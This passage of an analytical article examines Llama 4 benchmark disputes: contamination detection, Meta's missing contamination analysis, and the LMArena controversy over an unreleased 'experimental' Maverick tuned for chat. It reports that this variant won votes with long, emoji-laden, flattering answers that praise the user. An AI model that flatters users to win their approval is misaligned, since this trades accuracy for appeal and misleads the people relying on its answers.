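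Light contamination is hard to detect even when the model has had no further training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried several detectors on models whose makers had inserted test questions into the training text a known number of times. The detectors use the probabilities a model assigns to a text to judge whether that text was in its training data. Given one MMLU question that was in the training data and one that wasn't, they picked the right one 53 to 56 percent of the time when it had appeared once, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 16 copies they were right 68 to 79 percent of the time, and with 64 or more they were almost always right.

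These methods would therefore be most useful for detecting the contamination that inflates scores most, in which a model sees the same questions repeatedly. But no partial-prompt test of Scout or Maverick appears to be public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used such tests in November 2026 to check the base versions of four recent models against 20 benchmarks, but none of the models was a Llama. It warns that finding no matches does not establish that the training data were clean.

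A good test of Maverick would give both the base and chat versions no more than 60 percent of each question and ask them to complete the rest. It would also need new questions in the same style, and models from other companies for comparison. If several unrelated models can finish the same sentence, that sentence is probably just predictable.

Even a clear positive result would not show whether the contamination was deliberate. Anand searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for a 15-word passage from each MATH-500 problem. Of the 346 problems long enough to check, passages from 183 appeared, mostly in specialised mathematics data rather than ordinary web pages. A developer can therefore pick up test questions from a dataset it chose for good reasons. Even questions that only Maverick's chat version showed signs of having been trained on could have come from such a dataset, if someone added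 it in post-training without knowing what it contained.

### Meta's own contamination analysis

Meta has the training data, so it doesn't need to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. For Llama 3, it searched the training data for text that overlapped with benchmark questions, estimated how much the overlap had raised each score, and published this contamination analysis in 2024. It appears to have published nothing comparable for Llama 4.

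Meta could compare its model's results on questions that were in the training data with its results on questions that were not. Outsiders have no good substitute for this comparison. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found substantial matching text, together with the correct answer, for 13.8 percent. This shows that the questions are easy to come across, but it doesn't show that any particular model trained on them. The researchers estimated the effect on scores by assuming a fixed benefit from contamination.

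Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately insert a few test questions at known rates before training begins. Developers can then see how the model behaves on questions it has definitely memorised and correct its published scores. Ten such questions were enough to calibrate a simple detector. It is too late to do this for Llama 4, but Meta could still repeat its Llama 3 analysis if it has kept the data. To address the anonymous author's allegation, Meta would have to include the post-training data as well.

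## The LMArena dispute over an unreleased version

Outsiders could check Meta's science and coding scores by testing the released Maverick, but they couldn't do this for the LMArena score of 1417, which belonged to the experimental version. The evidence about that score comes from LMArena's votes, a sample of conversations the site published, and the released model's later rank.

### How votes become scores

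Visitors to LMArena type their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, or declare a tie. The score therefore measures what voters like, which includes accuracy only as far as they notice it.

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of one-on-one contests. It gives each model a strength and chooses the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. LMArena then rescales them so that, leaving ties aside, a model with score *R_A* should beat a model with score *R_B* with probability

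1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)).

The expected win rate between two models depends only on the difference between their scores. Models with equal scores are each expected to win half the time. A lead of 20 points gives an expected win rate of 53 percent, 100 points gives 64 percent, and 400 points gives 91 percent. Many models have similar scores, so a difference that a user would hardly notice in conversation can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

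### How Meta disclosed the experimental version

The experimental Maverick took second place with 1417 points, ahead of GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Meta disclosed that this was a special version. Its launch post attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and the small print under its chart described the model as "optimized for conversationality". The name on LMArena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was also a clue. But Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* points out that many users assumed the score belonged to the public release.

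Users noticed that the released Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, says that many people found the behaviour drastically different even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The explanation was in Meta's launch post.

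Lambert wrote that the released model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone. He found the experimental version "juvenile" and blamed it for damaging the release's technical reputation, because it was the easiest model to find and talk to.

### What the published battles show

LMArena responded to the complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes. The Decoder reported that the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than its opponents and often used emoticons. In a discussion on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, one reader joked that the first step to winning on LMArena was to "start by praising the user".

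LMArena could already estimate how much such habits matter. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that started the site, introduced "style control", which adds the length and formatting of answers to the statistical model so that a language model gets less credit for votes that its style would predict. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. The drop in points means little because the adjustment changes every model's score, but the drop in rank suggests that style contributed to its success. It still ranked fifth, so length and formatting cannot have been the whole reason.

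In a later analysis, LMArena also adjusted its rankings for emoji and tone. It had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each model's answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. A 64 percent win rate corresponds to a 100-point lead under the rating formula. The experimental Maverick dropped in rank after the adjustment, while Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose.

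This was an observational study, so it can't fully separate tone from quality. If better models also tend to write more cheerfully, some of the apparent benefit of cheerfulness comes from the quality of the models. A cleaner test would have one model give the same answer in two tones.

### LMArena's rebuke and the new ranking

On 7 April, LMArena criticised Meta in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to "optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible, and to add the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard.

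In response, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company often experiments with different variants of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. Although this explains why the variant existed, it does not explain why Meta included its score in the announcement of a different model.

Zuckerberg conceded in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that his team had tuned a version of Maverick for LMArena. He also said that optimising too much for such rankings "has led us astray" and had not produced the version that users of Meta's own assistant liked best. This may be why Meta released a different version, although he did not say so.

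LMArena was partly responsible for the confusion because it had put a model with "Experimental" in its name on the main leaderboard. A few weeks later, LMArena said its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick does not seem to have met that condition.

By 11 April the released Maverick was on the leaderboard in 32nd place, behind older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It scored about 1270, which was 147 points below the experimental version. By the rating formula, voters comparing the two versions should have preferred the experimental one about 70% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−147/400)) ≈ 0.70).

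The gap is large for two versions of one model, but 32nd place was not as bad as it sounds. The Decoder pointed out that many of the differences between neighbouring models were small, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Zuckerberg called great.

### How many versions did Meta test?

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined more broadly how developers used LMArena before a launch. Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. LMArena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers also ran a script that collected 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025. The script asked the anonymous models who they were, and if a model consistently named a company, the researchers attributed it to that company.

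*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard, compared with ten from Google. Another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images brought Meta's total to 43. The paper identified most of the Meta models from replies such as "Llama, trained by Meta." One, code-named spider, began an answer with "A refreshingly direct question!", much like the flattery that readers later noticed in the published battles. Meta was apparently trying out different personalities, though nobody has shown that spider became the experimental Maverick.

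The count is approximate because some attributions rest on one or two replies, and other companies' models built on Llama may also name it in their replies. Still, 14 of the 27 models each produced more than 20 replies identifying them as Meta's, so there is little doubt that Meta tested many versions. The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they could not establish that Meta picked the highest-scoring one.

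Several of the researchers, including the first author, work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Others work at universities and a non-profit institute. Cohere's involvement gave the researchers a motive to criticise LMArena, but it also let them run an experiment there.

In that test, two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

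LMArena also denied favouring big companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine models for Cohere since January. LMArena has counted more than 300 pre-release tests on the site. But Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and they say they didn't learn that some companies were testing several variants until they contacted the organisers in November 2024. The same rule may have applied to everyone, but some developers may not have known how to use it.

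### Luck or tuning?

The two sides disagreed most sharply about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and keeping the best. Singh and colleagues' estimates are inconsistent even in the revised paper.

| Estimate | Variants | Are they equally good? | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | No | About 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | No | About 50 |
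| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | Yes | 17.7 |
| LMArena | 50 | Yes | About 11 |

The first two figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants should increase the gain. The figure of 100 is probably left over from the first version of the paper. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical response, objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen, and that this choice determined the result.

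The last two rows are closer than they look. Both assume 3,000 votes per variant, which gives each score a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues multiplied this by √(2 ln *N*), where *N* is the number of variants, an approximation that overestimates the expected gain when *N* is small. The exact expected gain for 50 equally good variants is about 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11.

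The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much luck could have added to the experimental Maverick's score. Suppose that all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good and that each score had a standard error of 10 points, which is typical for about 1,200 votes. The highest of 27 such scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the true score, so Meta could expect to gain about 20 points by publishing only the best. With 3,000 votes per variant, the expected gain would be about 13 points.

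The gap between the two versions of Maverick was nearly 150 points, or about 15 standard errors. Lucky selection might account for a seventh of it. The rest must reflect a real difference in how much voters liked their answers.

Selection can still produce a large gain if the variants really differ, because the developer then finds a version that voters prefer, not just one that got lucky. But for the best of 27 variants to score 150 points above the average, their true scores would need a standard deviation of about 75 points, compared with the 20 that Singh and colleagues used in one of their examples. Minor changes to one training recipe would hardly produce a spread that wide. Someone would have had to train the variants to behave differently, which is what Zuckerberg said the team had done. Private testing may therefore have helped Meta find the style that voters preferred, but Meta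 must have created that style through tuning.

LMArena argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable when the developer releases that model, but Meta published one version's score and released a different version.

The reform that LMArena proposed would not have removed the experimental Maverick's lead. LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once, until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but voters really did prefer the experimental Maverick. The useful remedy in this case was the simpler one that LMArena had already applied in April, which was to rank the model that people could download.

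### Disclosed experiment or misleading marketing?

Meta's defenders can point out that the company labelled the model experimental in its announcement. Developers routinely test variants, and The Decoder thought others probably tuned their models for LMArena in similar ways. A company that wanted to deceive people could have left out the label, and users might then have taken much longer to discover that the model was an unreleased version.

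Critics thought the label was far from adequate. Lambert called the results "fake" and considered it a major slight to Meta's community not to release the model behind the company's main marketing claim. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, called the episode "classic Facebook 'smoke and mirrors.'"

The wording of the launch post favours the critics. Meta wrote that Maverick offered "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited the experimental version's score in the same sentence as support. That ratio matters to people choosing a model, and nobody could use the experimental version. The disclosure was accurate, but readers had to know what "experimental chat version" meant to realise that the score did not apply to the product. Misleading marketing is the better description, even if Meta did not intend to deceive anyone.

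The LMArena dispute was not about training on a test set, because LMArena has no answer key to leak. The closest equivalent would be training on prompts collected from the site, since some of them recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts their company received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. A developer with dozens of private variants would collect many prompts, but there is no evidence that Meta trained on them. A model trained on a prompt would also still need to produce an answer that voters liked.

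The affair nevertheless gave people a documented reason to distrust Meta's other scores, and LeCun's later remark about different models for different benchmarks gave them another. But the affair also weakens one argument for the anonymous allegation. Many users took their disappointment with the released Maverick as a sign that Meta had trained on the tests. Anyone who expected the model ranked second on LMArena would have been disappointed even if Meta had not done so, because it released a different model.
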